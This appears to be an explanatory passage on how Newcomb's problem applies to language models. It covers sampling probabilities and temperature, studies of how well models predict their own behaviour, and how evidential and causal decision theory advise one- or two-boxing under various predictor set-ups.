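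Evidence on whether models can predict their own behavior is mixed. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 model configurations to forecast how often they would do things like abandon a correct answer under pressure, and compared the forecasts with measured rates across nine tests. The correlation was 0.04 when the question only described the situation, and 0.24 when the model saw the exact test questions. But a model's forecasts for "capable AI agents in general" predicted its own behavior slightly better (0.28), as did the average of other models' forecasts about themselves (0.35). The models also forecast better behavior for themselves than they showed.

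Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*. In one test, a model answered an ethical dilemma ten times with reasoning, which gave an estimate of its odds of choosing each option. Then, without reasoning, it had to forecast its choice. GPT 5.2's forecasts were closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were. Over all their tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them.

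The two studies measured different behaviour, and neither included Newcomb's problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that models have better models of themselves than of others, but that this doesn't show they can observe their own processing. It describes a similar case in which models had to say which of two equally suitable decision rules they would use, and did only marginally better than chance.

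In Newcomb's problem, a language model might be able to infer the prediction from a general idea of how AI models behave. Nearly all of them endorse one-boxing, so a model that knew this, and knew that the predictor knew it was a language model, could work out that the opaque box was probably full. Neal's philosophy student is in the opposite position, because she can work out that her box is empty. Under both theories, the model should then take both boxes if it was sure enough that the opaque box was full. But if models generally reasoned this way, they would stop one-boxing and the prediction would be wrong.

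Telling the model its odds doesn't solve the problem either. If the predictor measures p = 0.88 and adds that figure to the prompt, the result is a different prompt with its own odds. The figure is accurate only if the model one-boxes 88% of the time when the prompt includes "0.88". If the model always takes both boxes when given its odds, the only accurate figure is 0.

Training runs into the same difficulty. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at forecasting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their forecasts partly described how they had behaved before.

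### Who chooses the odds, and when

A run of the model can't change the odds that the predictor read at the prompt. If the model comes up with a persuasive argument for one-boxing halfway through, the argument changes the odds only from that point on, because the odds at the prompt already included the chance that this would happen.

Neal reports that Wolfgang Spohn regards a person's choice as made before the prediction, even if they have never thought about the problem, because thinking about it only reveals a view they already had. Neal objects that people can reconsider and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn's description is partly right for a language model, since the weights and the prompt fix the odds of each answer in advance, but they don't fix which argument the model will write.

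The developer sets p in training, deliberately or not, and so has more control over it than the run does. If the predictor examines the finished weights, training comes before the prediction and helps to cause it. A causal decision theorist in charge of training would then aim for the odds that pay best, just as Bob chooses his robot's odds in the game that Kovařík and colleagues studied. Those odds are p = 1 under the proportional rule and p = 1/2 under a threshold of one half.

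The user can also affect the model's winnings by changing the temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 raises p to 0.98, which increases the model's average winnings from $880,916 to $982,032 under the proportional rule and reduces them by $101 under the threshold rule.

CDT's advice on how to train the model depends on when the predictor gets its information. Suppose the predictor based its forecast on a copy of the model saved halfway through training, much like the predictor in Cooper and colleagues' example that relies on DNA at birth. Nothing the developer did afterwards would change what is in the box, so CDT would recommend training the model to two-box from then on.

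Neal's conditions rule out any motive to influence future predictions or other participants' winnings, and he thinks this probably means that nobody can play twice. But a language model faces the problem every time someone pastes it into a chat. If the developer trains on those conversations, each run's choice can affect the odds that a later predictor reads, so one-boxing now may earn money for later runs. If the model cares about those runs, CDT can recommend one-boxing because of this causal effect.

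### Which set-ups are still Newcomb problems

A set-up counts as a Newcomb problem here if the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and EDT recommends one box while CDT recommends both. For a run with odds around 0.88, the recommendations are:

| Predictor | Run doesn't know its odds | Run knows its odds |
|---|---|---|
| Has the seed and foresees the answer, and the run is sure it isn't the predictor's | EDT one box, CDT two | EDT one box, CDT two |
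| Reads p, proportional rule or threshold of 1/2 | EDT one box, CDT two | Both theories: two boxes |
| Follows the majority of three runs | Both theories: one box | Both theories: one box |
| Reads p, fills the box only if p = 1 | Both theories: two boxes | Both theories: two boxes |

If a predictor predicts a language model's odds instead of its answer, the model still faces Newcomb's problem when it is unsure of its own odds. That is probably the normal case, since models forecast their own behaviour poorly. If the model knows its odds, the problem no longer arises when it answers. It arises only in choosing the odds, and only if someone chooses them too late to affect the prediction. Developers normally choose the odds before anyone can examine the weights, so they usually don't face a Newcomb problem.

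Nozick's rule, read as a rule about odds, fails most clearly. At any temperature above zero, softmax gives every token some probability, so a model that knows it is sampled without a cut-off such as top-p knows that the box is empty. The majority vote fails because the model's current run may be one of the three that decide what goes in the box, which gives CDT a reason to one-box too.

The top row depends on its last condition, which is hard to meet. Unless someone else has already computed the result and the predictor can copy it, the only sure way to predict a reasoning model's answer is to run the model with the same seed. The real run then cannot tell whether it is the predictor's run, and if it gives the two possibilities equal credence, CDT too recommends taking one box.

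Neal's advice for people may not carry over to AIs, which he treats as a separate case. He tells people to take one box only if the predictor simulates their thoughts, which no existing technology can do. But a predictor can simulate a language model by running a second copy of its weights with the same seed and software that always adds numbers in the same order. A causal decision theorist could therefore consistently advise a person to take both boxes and a model to take one.

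That advice assumes that the model can wonder which run it is in and cares what the real run earns. Nobody knows whether a language model has experiences, and if it has none, Neal's argument gives neither run a reason to think it might be the other. But the two runs will still produce the same answer, token for token, which is enough on the looser test that Cooper and colleagues suggest.
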